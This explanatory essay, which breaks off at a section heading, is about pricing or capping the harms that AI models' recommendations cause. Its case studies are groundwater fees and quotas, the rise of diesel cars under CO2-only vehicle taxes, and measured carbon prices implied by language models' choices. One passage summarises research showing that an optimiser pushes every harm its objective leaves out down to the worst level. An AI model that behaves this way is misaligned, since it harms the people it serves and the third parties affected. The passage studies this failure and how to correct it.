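An internal price doesn't limit the total harm, which depends on how many people still choose the harmful option. A cap does limit the total, but somebody has to decide which actions fit under it. Farmers who share an aquifer, a layer of underground rock that holds water, have tried both. Their results can help a provider decide whether to give its assistants a price or a harm budget, which caps the total harm they may cause together in a period.

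### The scarcity cost of groundwater

Unlike a traffic jam, which clears within hours, an aquifer can take many years to refill, so pumping today leaves less water for later. The scarcity cost of using water now is what that water would have been worth later, in today's money.

Suppose an acre-foot of water, enough to cover an acre one foot deep, would add $100 to farm profits in a drought ten years from now. At a discount rate of 3%, that is worth $74 today. But water moves underground, and by then half of it will be within reach of a neighbour's well. The farmer expects to lose only $37 by pumping it now, and will pump it for any use worth more than that. The other $37 is the neighbour's loss, and an assistant that schedules the farm's irrigation should add it to the cost of pumping as an internal price.

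In some places, a farm's own pumping causes only about half of the yearly fall in the water level under its well. *Conserving groundwater* (Smith and Andersson, 2025) reports a share of 47% in Colorado's San Luis Valley, where neighbours within a quarter of a mile caused the rest.

Fenichel, Abbott and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring the value of groundwater and other forms of natural capital*, estimated the value of water left in the ground in the Kansas part of the High Plains Aquifer. They treat the water as an asset, like a house that earns rent. For groundwater, their formula simplifies to

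*p* = (*d* + *g*) / (*r* + *m*)

Here *d* is the extra yearly profit from having one more acre-foot in the ground, *g* is the yearly rise in the water's price, and *r* is the discount rate. *m* is the share of the extra acre-foot that farmers pump out each year because it is there. If *d* is $1, *g* is zero and *r* is 3%, the water is worth $33 when *m* is zero but only $20 when *m* is 2%, because other people use up some of the saved water each year.

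Fenichel and colleagues valued the water at $17 an acre-foot with a 3% discount rate and $7 with a 7% rate, for the average acre between 1996 and 2005. At the 3% rate, the total value of the aquifer's water fell by about $110 million a year. Its volume fell by only 0.4% a year, while its value fell by 6.5%.

Most of that loss came from farmers switching to more efficient irrigation nozzles with the help of state subsidies. The nozzles made watering cheaper, so farmers irrigated more land and planted crops that need more water. Without this shift, Fenichel and colleagues calculate, the same withdrawals would have cost about $10 million a year. Their price therefore reflects how people manage the aquifer as well as how much water it holds. A provider that copied it would charge less for water where bad management had made the water less worth saving.

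### A fee in Colorado and a limit in Kansas

After a severe drought in 2002, Colorado threatened to shut down wells in the San Luis Valley. Farmers in the valley's largest groundwater district, Subdistrict 1, responded by charging themselves a fee for pumping. It began in 2011 at $45 an acre-foot, rose to $75 the next year and has been $150 since 2017. Pumping had previously cost $25 to $55. The fee applies only to net use, so a farmer who returns 100 acre-feet of river water to the aquifer and pumps 110 pays for 10.

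Smith, Andersson and colleagues (2017) found in *Responding to a Groundwater Crisis* that the fee reduced pumping by 33%. They compared changes in pumping inside the district with changes on nearby farms outside it. Pumping fell by 24 acre-feet per farm inside and rose by 55 outside, partly because rivers were low. If pumping would have risen as much inside without the fee, the fee saved 79 acre-feet per farm, or about 30% of earlier use. A more detailed statistical model gives a slightly larger reduction. The estimate would be too high if the fee led outside farmers to pump more, for example by leaving more water within their reach.

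The fee let farmers choose how to save water. They planted less alfalfa than they would have without the fee, left more land unplanted, and put less water on most crops. But potato growers barely changed how much they watered each acre, because potatoes are valuable and need the water.

But the aquifer has not recovered. Smith and Andersson report that it held 1.21 million acre-feet less in 2023 than in 2000. They roughly estimate that the loss would have been 2.38 million without the fee and a programme that pays farmers to leave land unplanted. Later research found that the saving stayed near 30% even after the fee reached $150. The fee probably prevented a much worse decline, but it was too low to restore the aquifer through years of drought.

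Farmers in a part of Sheridan County, Kansas, known as Sheridan 6, chose a pumping limit instead. According to *Adaptation to an irrigation water restriction imposed through local governance* (Drysdale and Hendricks, 2018), each farmer received a uniform five-year quota and could trade it within the district. Drysdale and Hendricks compared these farmers with others two to five miles outside the boundary and found that the limit reduced water use by 26%. Most of the saving came from putting less water on the same crops, which probably cost farmers less in the short run than taking land out of irrigation would have.

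A limit makes the total predictable, but the total can still be wrong. Estimates of the cut needed to stabilise the aquifer in western Kansas run from about 21% to about 80%, so a 26% cut might be enough or far too little.

The two places differ, so their results don't show which method is better. Smith and Andersson point out that San Luis Valley crops earn nearly ten times as much per acre, so farmers there could afford a fee, and that the district needed the revenue to compensate river users downstream. Kansas farmers mostly grew corn, so a uniform quota suited them. A fee also charges farmers for the water they still use, while a free quota does not. This difference doesn't apply to a price inside an AI assistant's objective function, since nobody pays it.

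Colorado's farmers have since moved towards a cap. They have until 2031 to restore the aquifer to a set level, and the Monte Vista Journal's *RGWCD Subdistrict No. 1 approves amended plan* reports that the state could otherwise shut off about 3,000 wells. A new plan would raise the fee to $500. *Judge ends trial with exhortation to ‘move forward’* (Lopez, 2026) reports that the plan would also limit pumping to the amount of river water that flows into the district, averaged over five years.

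A farmer who uses less than their share can sell the rest to a neighbour. When the fee is $150, most farmers pay it, and they trade only about 1,700 acre-feet a year out of 300,000 pumped. Smith and Andersson expect an active market at $500, where the fee would act almost as a fine for exceeding the cap.

The district's board adopted the plan in January 2023 (Alamosa Citizen, *Water trial of the century delayed*, 2025), but opponents challenged it in court. The trial ended in July 2026, with final filings due by Thanksgiving. In October the plan was still only a proposal. *A Colorado Water Trial Could Decide the Future of an Agricultural Valley* (Payne, 2026) described its cost to farmers as steep.

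The $17 for Kansas is an estimate of the future profit lost by pumping one more acre-foot, while Colorado's $500 is meant to bring pumping down to a limit, so the two are not directly comparable. Damage-based and target-based carbon prices differ in the same way.

### How a cap produces a price

Suppose an assistant receives three requests, each of which would use one unit of a shared resource. They are worth $10, $6 and $2 to the users, and the cap is two units. The best choice is to accept the first two, which are worth $16 in total.

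An internal price can produce the same result while the assistant considers each request separately. At a price of $4, the scores are $6, $2 and −$2, so the assistant refuses only the third. Any price between $2 and $6 works.

| Internal price | Requests accepted | Total value to users |
|---|---|---|
| Below $2 | 3 | $18 |
| $2 to $6 | 2 | $16 |
| $6 to $10 | 1 | $10 |
| Above $10 | 0 | $0 |

The cap's shadow price lies between $2 and $6, because adding a third unit would allow the $2 request and removing a unit would exclude the $6 request. With thousands of requests, the lowest value admitted and the highest value excluded are usually so close that the shadow price is almost a single number.

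The same reasoning works when each request *i* has several options that cause different amounts of harm. The assistant wants the highest total benefit, ΣᵢBᵢ, with total harm Σᵢqᵢ no greater than a cap *Q*. The standard method is to subtract a charge μ for each unit over the cap:

Σᵢ*B*ᵢ − μ(Σᵢ*q*ᵢ − *Q*) = Σᵢ(*B*ᵢ − μ*q*ᵢ) + μ*Q*

The last term is the same whatever the assistant does, so the assistant can maximise each *B*ᵢ − μ*q*ᵢ separately. This is the score from the bridge example, with μ as the internal price. If the resulting choices use exactly *Q* units, no other choices within the cap can have a higher total benefit. Their total charge would be no larger, so a higher benefit would give them a higher total score, and the assistant has already maximised that score.

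Sometimes no price brings the total exactly to the cap. If all three requests were worth $6, the assistant would accept all of them at any lower price and refuse all of them at any higher one. At exactly $6, it would need a lottery or another tie-breaker.

### Finding the price by trial and error

A provider rarely knows in advance what every request will be worth, but it can adjust the price as it measures the harm:

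new price = old price + *s* × (total harm − budget)

The price never goes below zero, and *s* sets the size of each step. Suppose the same three requests arrive every day, the budget is two units, and *s* is $1.50. If the price starts at zero, the assistant accepts all three requests, so the price rises to $1.50 and then to $3. At $3 the assistant accepts two a day, and the price stops changing. If the price starts at $8, the assistant accepts only one request, so the price falls to $6.50 and then to $5, where it also stops changing.

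If *s* is $7, the price alternates between zero and $7, and the assistant accepts three requests one day and one the next. Average use is two units, so the budget appears to work, but users get an average of $14 a day instead of $16. A provider therefore needs small steps and should check how much the price swings as well as whether average use meets the budget.

Colorado's farmers followed a slow version of this rule by voting for higher fees when the aquifer failed to recover. As their experience shows, the rule's main weakness is that the price rises only after the harm has happened. For harm with predictable peaks, such as holiday traffic, the provider should use a forecast to raise the price in advance.

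In constrained reinforcement learning, designers set a limit on an agent's expected harm and train the agent to maximise its reward minus a penalty for harm. The training program finds the price, which is the penalty per unit of harm, by raising it when measured harm exceeds the limit and lowering it when harm is below it.

This helps because reward has no natural unit. If designers multiplied the agent's own rewards by ten, the update rule would raise the penalty about tenfold and restore the same behaviour. They still need to set a limit in minutes or tonnes, but they don't have to convert it into points of reward.

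However, the limit usually applies to average harm in training, so an agent can meet it and still cause a great deal of harm on some days. The penalty also suits only the training conditions, so if the agent later gets twice as many requests, its total harm can double without any change in its behaviour. To follow a changing price without more training, the model would need to take the current price as an input.

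### When a price does better than a cap

If the provider knew exactly how much users would gain from each unit, a price and a cap would work equally well. In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman compared them for a regulator who must fix one or the other before knowing how strong demand will be. In the simplest version, with straight-line curves, the expected advantage of a price over a cap is

σ² × (*b* − *h*) / (2*b*²)

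Here *b* is how fast the benefit of one more unit falls as use rises, *h* is how fast the harm from one more unit rises, and σ² measures the uncertainty about demand. The price does better than the cap if *b* is larger than *h*.

For example, suppose the first unit is worth $12 when demand is high and $8 when it is low, with equal probability, and each further unit is worth $1 less. The provider expects the best level of use to be six units, where one more unit does $4 of harm. It can set either a price of $4 or a cap of six units. The table shows the results when demand is high, and the losses are the same when demand is low.

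| Harm from one more unit | Best use | Use with the price | Loss with the price | Use with the cap | Loss with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always $4 | 8 | 8 | $0 | 6 | $2.00 |
| Rises by $3 per unit | 6.5 | 8 | $4.50 | 6 | $0.50 |

A price works better when each extra unit of use does the same harm, because it lets use rise with demand, as it should. When the harm per unit climbs steeply as use grows, use should barely change, and a cap comes closer to that. Uncertainty only about the harm doesn't favour either method, because neither makes users respond to the actual harm. The wide range of carbon damage estimates is therefore not an argument for a cap.

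A price suits carbon emissions. One year's emissions add little to the carbon dioxide already in the air, so the damage from one more tonne depends little on how much people emit that year, and even less on how much one provider's users emit. The case for a cap would be stronger near a known climate tipping point, but a single provider could not keep the world below it.

If a provider had to set one number for the whole month, congestion might be better controlled by a cap on the cars it sends down each road at peak times than by a price, because delay grows quickly as a road fills up. Under the Bureau of Public Roads formula with β = 4, doubling the traffic multiplies the marginal external cost by 16. But Weitzman's comparison assumes that the regulator can't adjust, and a navigation app can recalculate its price every few minutes, which removes much of the cap's advantage.

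For groundwater, the choice between a fee and a cap depends on how much water is left. An extra acre-foot from a deep aquifer does about the same harm whether farmers pump a lot or a little that year, so a fee works well. Near a level at which wells run dry or the state shuts them off, each extra acre-foot can do far more harm, so a cap is safer. This supports Colorado's move towards a cap as its deadline approaches. Droughts strengthen the case for a cap, since they raise demand for groundwater while reducing the flow that replaces it.

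A strict yearly cap could ruin a harvest in a drought. Sheridan 6's five-year quota lets farmers use more in dry years and less in wet ones. Colorado's plan would also let a farmer exceed the limit by paying $500 an acre-foot. A provider could copy this by setting a maximum internal price. If the update rule would otherwise push the price above the maximum, the assistant would exceed its budget rather than refuse requests worth much more than the harm.

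### A harm budget for a whole provider

A harm budget can catch mistakes that a price per action misses. If a provider underestimates how many users will take a harmful option, or uses the emissions factor for charging one car when it is charging a million cars, the measured total will show the error. Outsiders can also compare that total with a published limit without judging thousands of separate recommendations. But the provider still has to measure the harm, and a bad estimate makes a budget as unreliable as a price.

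Growth in users causes the first difficulty. Suppose the number of users doubles, so the assistant receives two requests worth $10, two worth $6 and two worth $2, but the cap stays at two. The shadow price rises to between $6 and $10, and the assistant now refuses the $6 requests it used to accept. This makes sense for a road or an aquifer with a fixed capacity, but little sense for carbon if the new users came from a rival, because total emissions haven't changed and a tonne does no more damage than before. A budget per user would avoid this, but total harm could then grow without limit.

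A provider can also waste its budget by accepting requests in the order they arrive. If the $2, $6 and $10 requests arrive in that order, the assistant accepts the first two and has no budget left for the most valuable one. Users get $8 of value instead of $16, and they learn to make requests early in the month. Charging $4 from the start avoids this. The provider should therefore use the budget to set the price, not to shut the assistant off when the budget runs out.

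Rivals can undo much of the benefit of a cap. If an assistant refuses to book a flight and the user books it elsewhere, the provider's total falls but the user still flies. If 60% of refused travellers do this, a reported cut of 1,000 tonnes reduces their emissions by only 400 tonnes. A tighter cap would make the provider's record look better while driving away more users.

One answer is a cap that covers all providers. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes tradable permits for the power that AI companies use to run their models for customers. A regulator would give out the permits for free, efficient companies could sell their surplus, and any company that exceeded its allowance would pay a heavy penalty. The proposal covers only the companies' own power use, but the same kind of market could in principle cover the congestion or emissions that their assistants cause.

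Their derivation again links a cap to a price. In their model, each extra unit of computation benefits a company less than the last and costs it a constant *a*. If permits trade at a price *b*, the company behaves as if the cost were *a* + *b*, because it can't sell a permit it uses. The shadow price of its own cap equals *b*. In one of the simplest settings of their formula, where *a* is 1 and *b* is 3, the company halves its computation.

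However, Bornstein and Bedi would give each company permits in proportion to its computation, so that growing companies don't run short or move abroad. Total permits could then grow with the industry, so the cap would do much less to limit the total. Their derivation also assumes that each company's allowance is fixed, but a company that computes more would later receive more permits. This weakens its reason to compute less, although it would still gain by using less power per computation.

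A provider that sets its own limit can choose one so loose that the internal price stays at zero. Subdistrict 1 formed only after a majority of its landowners signed a petition. Farmers in the valley had earlier helped defeat a statewide proposal for a $40 fee by nearly three to one, but the local fee kept the money in the valley and protected water they depended on. Some irrigators still went to court over how the new plan shares the burden. Commuters are in a similar position, since the drivers who cause a traffic jam also sit in it. But most people harmed by carbon emissions will never use the assistant, so a vote among its users would leave them out.

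## European car taxes that counted only carbon dioxide: harm moving to what is not priced

A price or cap covers only the harms someone has chosen to measure. If an assistant penalizes one harm and ignores another, it may recommend options that cause less of the first and more of the second. This shift of harm from what is priced to what is not is called leakage. For example, a congestion price on main roads can push cars into side streets. European car taxes caused leakage on a much larger scale by rewarding low carbon dioxide emissions, which encouraged people to buy diesels.

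### How carbon taxes promoted diesel

Diesel engines burn less fuel than petrol engines. Linn (2016), in *Interactions between Climate and Local Air Pollution Policies*, puts a diesel's carbon dioxide emissions about 20% below those of an otherwise identical petrol car. But diesels emit more nitrogen oxides, gases that harm the lungs and help form fine particles and smog. A tax based only on carbon dioxide makes the diesel cheaper to own, even if it makes city air worse.

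*Fiscal policy and CO2 emissions of new passenger cars in the EU* (2015) reports that an extra 10 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre raised a car's registration tax by an average of €130 in 2001 and €350 in 2010.

The effect is clearest in Ireland, which switched from taxing engine size to taxing carbon dioxide in July 2008. Within a month, diesel's share of new cars had jumped to about 80%. Petrov and Ryan (2019), in *Vehicle Tax Design and Car Purchase Choices*, used British sales to estimate what would have happened without the reform. They found that the reform cut the official emissions of new cars by 8 to 11 grams per kilometre and raised diesel's share by 18 to 29 percentage points, depending on the statistical model.

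Britain began basing its car taxes on carbon dioxide in 2001. Diesel's share of new British cars rose from 18% that year to 48% in 2015, according to official figures cited in *The impact on passenger car emissions associated with the promotion and demise* (Wilson, Farren and colleagues, 2023). Officials generally understood the harm to air quality when they designed the taxes, but gave priority to the climate.

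Other policies also favoured diesel. Most EU countries taxed diesel fuel 10–40% less than petrol, according to the campaign group Transport & Environment. EU carbon dioxide targets were looser for heavier cars, which Transport & Environment (2017) argues helped diesels. Miravete, Moral and Thurk (2018), in *Fuel taxation, emissions policy, and competitive advantage*, write that these policies raised the profits of European carmakers, who made most of the diesels.

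Linn (2014), in *Explaining the Adoption of Diesel Fuel Passenger Cars in Europe*, attributes the adoption of diesel cars mainly to vehicle taxes and to how much buyers would pay for lower fuel costs. Cheap diesel fuel was probably not the main cause. Of the nine countries Linn studied, the Netherlands had the largest price advantage for diesel fuel, but it had the smallest share of diesel cars for most of 2002–2010.

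### Legal limits and real emissions

European law did limit nitrogen oxides, but it allowed diesels to emit more. The limits are in grams per kilometre:

| Standard | Starting year | Petrol limit | Diesel limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro 3 | 2000 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Euro 4 | 2005 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Euro 5 | 2009 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Euro 6 | 2014 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

Carmakers had to meet these limits in a laboratory, and emissions on the road were much higher. Wilson and colleagues analysed more than 600,000 roadside measurements of British cars and found that diesels first registered in 2015 emitted an average of 0.635 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, more than three times the Euro 5 limit and almost eight times the Euro 6 limit. That year, the "Dieselgate" scandal revealed that Volkswagen had tampered with its cars to pass the tests. Regulators later added tests on real roads, and the average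 for diesels registered in 2022 was 0.182 grams, still more than twice the Euro 6 limit.

By then, diesel's share of new British cars had fallen to 8%. In the EU, petrol and diesel cars together made up only 35.5% of new registrations in 2025, according to the carmakers' association ACEA.

### Health costs and carbon savings

Wilson and colleagues estimate that the growth of diesel in Britain will add 721,000 tonnes of nitrogen oxides over about three decades, more than the country emitted in 2021. At the official damage cost of £8,148 a tonne, this comes to £5.9 billion. The estimate compares actual sales with a scenario in which diesel's share stayed at its 1998–2000 level, so it may include emissions from growth that would have happened without government promotion.

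They don't estimate how much carbon dioxide the switch saved. At the British carbon value of £273 a tonne, it would have to save about 22 million tonnes to offset the £5.9 billion. If diesels saved 20 grams of carbon dioxide for every extra 0.55 grams of nitrogen oxides they emitted, the saving would be about 26 million tonnes, and its value would slightly exceed the £5.9 billion.

This result depends on a low value for nitrogen oxides. The British government's guidance, *Air quality appraisal*, counts only damage inside the United Kingdom. Umweltbundesamt's *Handbook on Environmental Value Factors* (2026) gives a figure more than four times as high for German traffic. At German values, the extra nitrogen oxides would cost about €28 billion, while the carbon saving would be worth €9 billion at €350 a tonne. Some researchers doubt that the diesel boom helped the climate at all, partly because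 older diesels emitted soot, which also causes warming.

### An assistant that chooses a car

Suppose an assistant is choosing between the petrol and diesel versions of a car, which suit the user equally well. The diesel emits 20 grams less carbon dioxide per kilometre but 0.55 grams more nitrogen oxides, a realistic gap for a car from 2015. At €350 per tonne of carbon dioxide, the saving is worth 0.70 cents per kilometre, so an assistant that prices only carbon dioxide picks the diesel.

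Umweltbundesamt values the damage from a kilogram of nitrogen oxides from traffic at €38.84, with €37.10 for harm to health and the rest for damage to crops and buildings. The extra nitrogen oxides therefore cost 2.14 cents per kilometre. Over 150,000 kilometres, the assistant records a benefit of €1,050 but causes a net harm of about €2,150.

The break-even price is about €12.70 a kilogram; some published values are higher and others lower. The table includes three from the Dutch consultancy CE Delft, whose *Erratum Environmental Prices Handbook* (2025) gives averages for the EU.

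| Value of nitrogen oxides | Cost of the extra 0.55 g | Less harmful car |
|---|---|---|
| €7.20 a kilogram (CE Delft, low) | 0.40 cents | Diesel, by 0.30 cents |
| €10.50 (CE Delft, central) | 0.58 cents | Diesel, by 0.12 cents |
| €17.20 (CE Delft, high) | 0.95 cents | Petrol, by 0.25 cents |
| €38.84 (Umweltbundesamt) | 2.14 cents | Petrol, by 1.44 cents |

CE Delft's figures cover only the fine particles that nitrogen oxides form. Umweltbundesamt also leaves out the direct harm from breathing nitrogen dioxide, and considers its values conservative. But a higher carbon price favours the diesel. At Germany's other figure of €1,000 a tonne, the carbon saving is worth 2.0 cents, almost as much as the damage from the nitrogen oxides. If the diesel saved 30 grams instead of 20, the saving would exceed the damage at that price.

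The age of the car matters too. All the nitrogen oxides from an average 2022 diesel cost about 0.7 cents per kilometre at the German value, so a carbon-only price is much less likely to lead buyers to the wrong car. The reversal may not occur for every diesel, but an assistant that values nitrogen oxides at zero cannot detect it when it does.

### Why optimisation drives down what the objective omits

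The diesel case illustrates a general problem with incomplete objectives. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with *L* features, and people want more of each. Each feature has a minimum level, and resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another. The agent's objective rewards only *J* of the features, where *J* is less than *L*, and the agent optimises until its score is as high as possible.

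If this process settles, every feature omitted from the objective ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a feature in the objective, and get a higher score, so the process would not have settled.

In their example, a content recommender affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. People value the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. If all four start at 5, the total is 20. If the last two can't go below zero, an agent that maximises only revenue and engagement quality raises each of those to about 7.1 and reduces the other two to zero, so the total drops to 14.1.

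Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large if an omitted feature can fall far enough. The result requires that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it impossible or undesirable. One set of conditions that guarantees this includes diminishing returns, meaning that each feature matters less, relative to the resources it uses, as there is more of it.

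They prove that two remedies work under further assumptions. One is to make the agent keep every omitted feature at its starting level, so that a suitably chosen objective can rise only if people are better off. This is hard in practice because designers may not know what they have left out.

The other remedy is for people to update the objective regularly, each time including the features that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. Each update then makes people better off, as long as the agent wastes no resources and changes the world slowly relative to how often people update the objective. If the agent may waste resources, switching it off immediately gives the best worst-case outcome. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible outcome if people choose the right pair of features at each update.

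A car-buying assistant fits these assumptions only loosely. It chooses from a few dozen models, so the damage from each purchase can't exceed that of the dirtiest car on sale. The objective also includes the user's benefit, which stops the assistant from pursuing low carbon emissions without regard to the user. Some options, such as electric cars, can reduce both carbon dioxide and nitrogen oxides from the exhaust, whereas an agent at the limit of its resources always has to trade one feature for another.

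The reason for the decline still applies. If two cars are otherwise equal, the assistant will accept any amount of nitrogen oxides to save one gram of carbon dioxide. The comparison with the car taxes also becomes closer if millions of buyers rely on the same assistant, because carmakers can then design cars to score well. They could save money on exhaust controls that don't affect the score, and the cars on offer would become dirtier.

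### The theory of the second best

In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published their theory of the second best, which showed that when one condition for the best outcome can't be met, meeting all the others may make things worse. Setting the price of carbon equal to the damage it does is the right policy when every other harm is also priced correctly, but not necessarily when nitrogen oxides have no price.

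If carbon is the only harm with a price, the best carbon price is

*p* = *D* − *r* × *N*

Here *D* is the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide, *N* is the damage from a kilogram of nitrogen oxides, and *r* is the extra kilograms of nitrogen oxides emitted for each tonne of carbon dioxide the price avoids. If the price reduces both emissions, *r* is negative and the best carbon price is higher than *D*.

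Linn's results allow a rough estimate of *r*. He simulated a carbon-based vehicle tax in nine European countries and found that it cut new cars' average carbon dioxide emissions per kilometre by 1.3% but raised their nitrogen oxide emissions by 3.6%. Suppose the average new car emits 150 grams of carbon dioxide and 0.2 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. Each tonne of carbon dioxide avoided then adds 3.7 kilograms of nitrogen oxides, which cost €143 at the German value. This lowers the best carbon price from €350 to €207 per tonne.

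A fuel tax that saved as much carbon raised nitrogen oxides by only a tenth as much, because fewer buyers switched from petrol to diesel. If buyers responded this way, the best price would be about €336. The size of the leakage therefore depends on how people reduce the priced harm. Linn notes that a cruder analysis of the same data, based on national totals, would have made the vehicle tax look better, so the comparison depends on the method.

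### Ways to reduce leakage

The most direct remedy is to put a rough price on the missing harm. If nitrogen oxides are the only thing missing from the assistant's objective, any price between zero and their true damage will either improve its choices or leave them unchanged. CE Delft's central value is too low to change the choice in the example, but it would stop the assistant from recommending a diesel that emitted 0.7 grams more than the petrol car. Ireland has since added a charge for nitrogen oxides to its car tax, and the OECD has advised it to consider whether the charge reflects the social cost of those emissions.

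Adding one harm to the calculation can reveal another that is still missing. The catalysts in petrol cars produce ammonia, which also helps form fine particles. Wilson and colleagues found that petrol cars emitted 0.025 to 0.078 grams more ammonia per kilometre than diesels. At German values, this extra ammonia costs at most 0.25 cents per kilometre, much less than the petrol car's advantage of 1.44 cents. A provider can stop adding harms when even the largest plausible value of those still missing would not change the choice.

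An assistant could instead price carbon only where carbon dioxide and nitrogen oxides rise and fall together. For example, it could use the price to compare two petrol cars, since the more efficient one will usually emit less of both, but not to compare petrol with diesel. This avoids the worst mistakes but gives up any carbon saving that would have been worth a small increase in nitrogen oxides.

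Limits on unpriced harms are closer to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first remedy. The provider could rule out any car that emits more nitrogen oxides than the one the assistant would have chosen without a carbon price. This prevents the carbon price from increasing nitrogen oxide emissions, without anyone having to value them. But it would also rule out a car that saved 100 grams of carbon dioxide, worth 3.5 cents, because it emitted an extra 0.05 grams of nitrogen oxides, which do 0.2 cents of harm. A limit also works only if the measurements are accurate, and the laboratory tests were not.

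Monitoring can catch unpriced harms if someone measures them. The provider could compare the options its assistant recommends with and without the carbon price, and check whether any of a broad list of other harms increase when the price is included. It could then update the objective, as in the second remedy.

Monitoring may be too slow for cars. Irish buyers switched to diesel within a month, but Wilson and colleagues assume that a British car lasts 14 years. Britain's extra nitrogen oxide emissions peaked in 2018, 17 years after the tax change and three years after Dieselgate. The later move away from diesel avoided only 41,000 tonnes of nitrogen oxides, because new diesels had become much cleaner. Monitoring works better for route and booking recommendations, which a provider can change the next day.

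### When a partial price beats none

A carbon price above the second-best level can still be better than no price. Suppose the amount of carbon dioxide avoided rises in proportion to the price. The cheapest reductions then cost users almost nothing and the most expensive cost as much as the price, so the average cost is half the price. If the price equals the carbon damage per tonne, *D*, each tonne avoided costs users *D*/2 on average. The price therefore does more good than harm if the leaked damage per tonne avoided is less than *D*/2.

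At €350 a tonne, the threshold is €175. The leaked damage of €143 is below that, so charging the full carbon price is better than charging nothing, but it achieves only about half the gain of the best price. If cars emitted twice as much nitrogen oxides as assumed, the leaked damage would be €287, the full price would be worse than none, and the best price would be €63.

The results of real taxes have varied within this range. *An assessment of the social costs and benefits of vehicle tax reform* in Ireland concludes that the switch to diesel reduced the reform's overall benefits. In *The Norwegian CO2-differentiated motor vehicle registration tax, an extended Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Eskeland and Yan (2021) found that Norway's tax reduced air pollution overall, because the extra pollution from buyers who switched to diesel was smaller than the reduction from more efficient cars. Norway also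 exempted electric cars from the tax, so buyers could avoid it without choosing a diesel.

Even so, Eskeland and Yan consider Norway's carbon savings expensive, because the tax rate was far above most estimates of the damage from carbon. A provider should therefore check both the size of its carbon price and what users are likely to switch to. If the main alternative is an electric car or a train, a carbon price alone will probably help. If it is an older diesel, the assistant should not use a carbon price without at least a rough price for nitrogen oxides.

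## The carbon prices language models already apply

An assistant may apply a carbon price even if its provider never set one. When a language model chooses between a cheap flight and a cleaner, more expensive one, its choice implies a price for carbon dioxide. A provider should measure this implicit price before adding its own. If a model already acts as if a tonne of carbon dioxide cost $150, telling it to subtract another $190 per tonne could make it count the same harm twice.

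### Finding the point of indifference

The basic test offers the model two tickets that differ only in fare and emissions, then varies the gap between the fares. Suppose the cleaner ticket emits 100 kilograms less. If the model always picks it for $10 extra and never for $30 extra, the implicit price is between $100 and $300 a tonne. If the model picks it half the time at $20 extra, it is indifferent there, and the price is

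$20 / 0.1 tonnes = $200 a tonne

A single choice only bounds the carbon price. A model that refuses to pay $30 to avoid 100 kilograms of emissions applies less than $300 a tonne, but the figure could be $190 or zero. The tester also needs to vary the emissions. At $200 a tonne, a model should pay up to $2 to avoid 10 kilograms and up to $200 to avoid a tonne. If it pays up to $20 in both cases, it is responding to which option is cleaner and not to how much cleaner it is, so no price per tonne describes its behaviour. The logit model used earlier for hotel rooms can estimate the price from many varied choices.

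### Asking for the price directly

In *Greener Than Humans?*, Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) put questions from German environmental surveys to 31 models from the United States, Europe and China, and added two about carbon dioxide. One asked how many euros emitting a tonne should cost, and the other asked what a tonne costs society. The models had to reply in German with a single number and no explanation.

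Most answers were between €50 and €200, well below the €300 that the German Environment Agency then recommended for 2024 with a 1% time preference, and further below its newer figures of €350 and €1,000. Eleven models gave answers of up to €100, close to the average of €73.43 that EU permits sold for at auction in 2025. Those models may have been repeating a familiar market price instead of estimating damage, though the answers alone can't show this.

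Most models estimate that a tonne costs society at least as much as they say it "should" cost. Kunkel and colleagues suggest that "should" brings in other considerations, such as the burden on households. This gap matters for an assistant because its provider could get a different price depending on which question it asked.

A model's stated willingness to pay correlated only weakly with its scores for environmental concern and beliefs, and with how much carbon dioxide a user would save by following its advice. On both concern and beliefs, 19 of the 31 models scored above the average German. Kunkel and colleagues found no systematic link between a model's answers and its size, release year or country of origin, so a provider can't guess the price from those characteristics.

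They also warn against putting too much weight on the monetary answers. When they asked about spending to preserve ecosystems, changing the unit from billions to trillions could change one model's answer by orders of magnitude. For nitrogen, answers ranged from a few euros to thousands, while the German agency's average damage figure is €106,806. An assistant that acted on a carbon price of €100 and a nitrogen price of a few euros would repeat the mistake of the European car taxes.

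### A flight from New York to Los Angeles

A stated price matters only if the model acts on it. Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, tested choices instead. They asked six models, 100 times each, to pick a return flight from New York to Los Angeles, and gave the same task to 100 Americans. These were the options:

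| Flight | Fare | Carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|
| A | $400, $420 or $440, depending on the version | 410 kg |
| B | $419 | 450 kg |
| C | $429 | 435 kg |
| D | $400 | 450 kg |

When flight A costs $420, choosing it over D means paying $20 to avoid 40 kilograms, or $500 a tonne. When A costs $440, the implied carbon price is $1,000 a tonne. Both are far above most models' stated prices in the German study, which were between €50 and €200. At the EPA's $190 a tonne, avoiding 40 kilograms would be worth only $7.60, so the assistant would book flight D.

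With flight A as the greenest and a more expensive option, the models and people chose it at these rates:

| Who chose | Share choosing flight A |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | about 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 50% |
| People | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o | no more than 17% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% |

The zeros don't show that Llama 2 and Gemini ignored emissions, because a model that applied $400 a tonne would also have refused flight A. The 50% could mean that Llama 3.1 and Claude were close to indifferent at a very high carbon price, or that something other than the price determined their choices. When Arunasalam and colleagues reordered the options in their multiple-choice tasks, all six models made substantially different choices.

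The 28% for people also means something different from a model's 50%. Each person answered once, so roughly a quarter of them were willing to pay the extra fare. A model's 50% comes from repeated runs of the same system, so two users with identical requests could get different flights by chance. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. The design is still useful, especially because B costs more than D for the same emissions, so a model that often picks B is not trading money against carbon.

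### Order, wording and the form of the question

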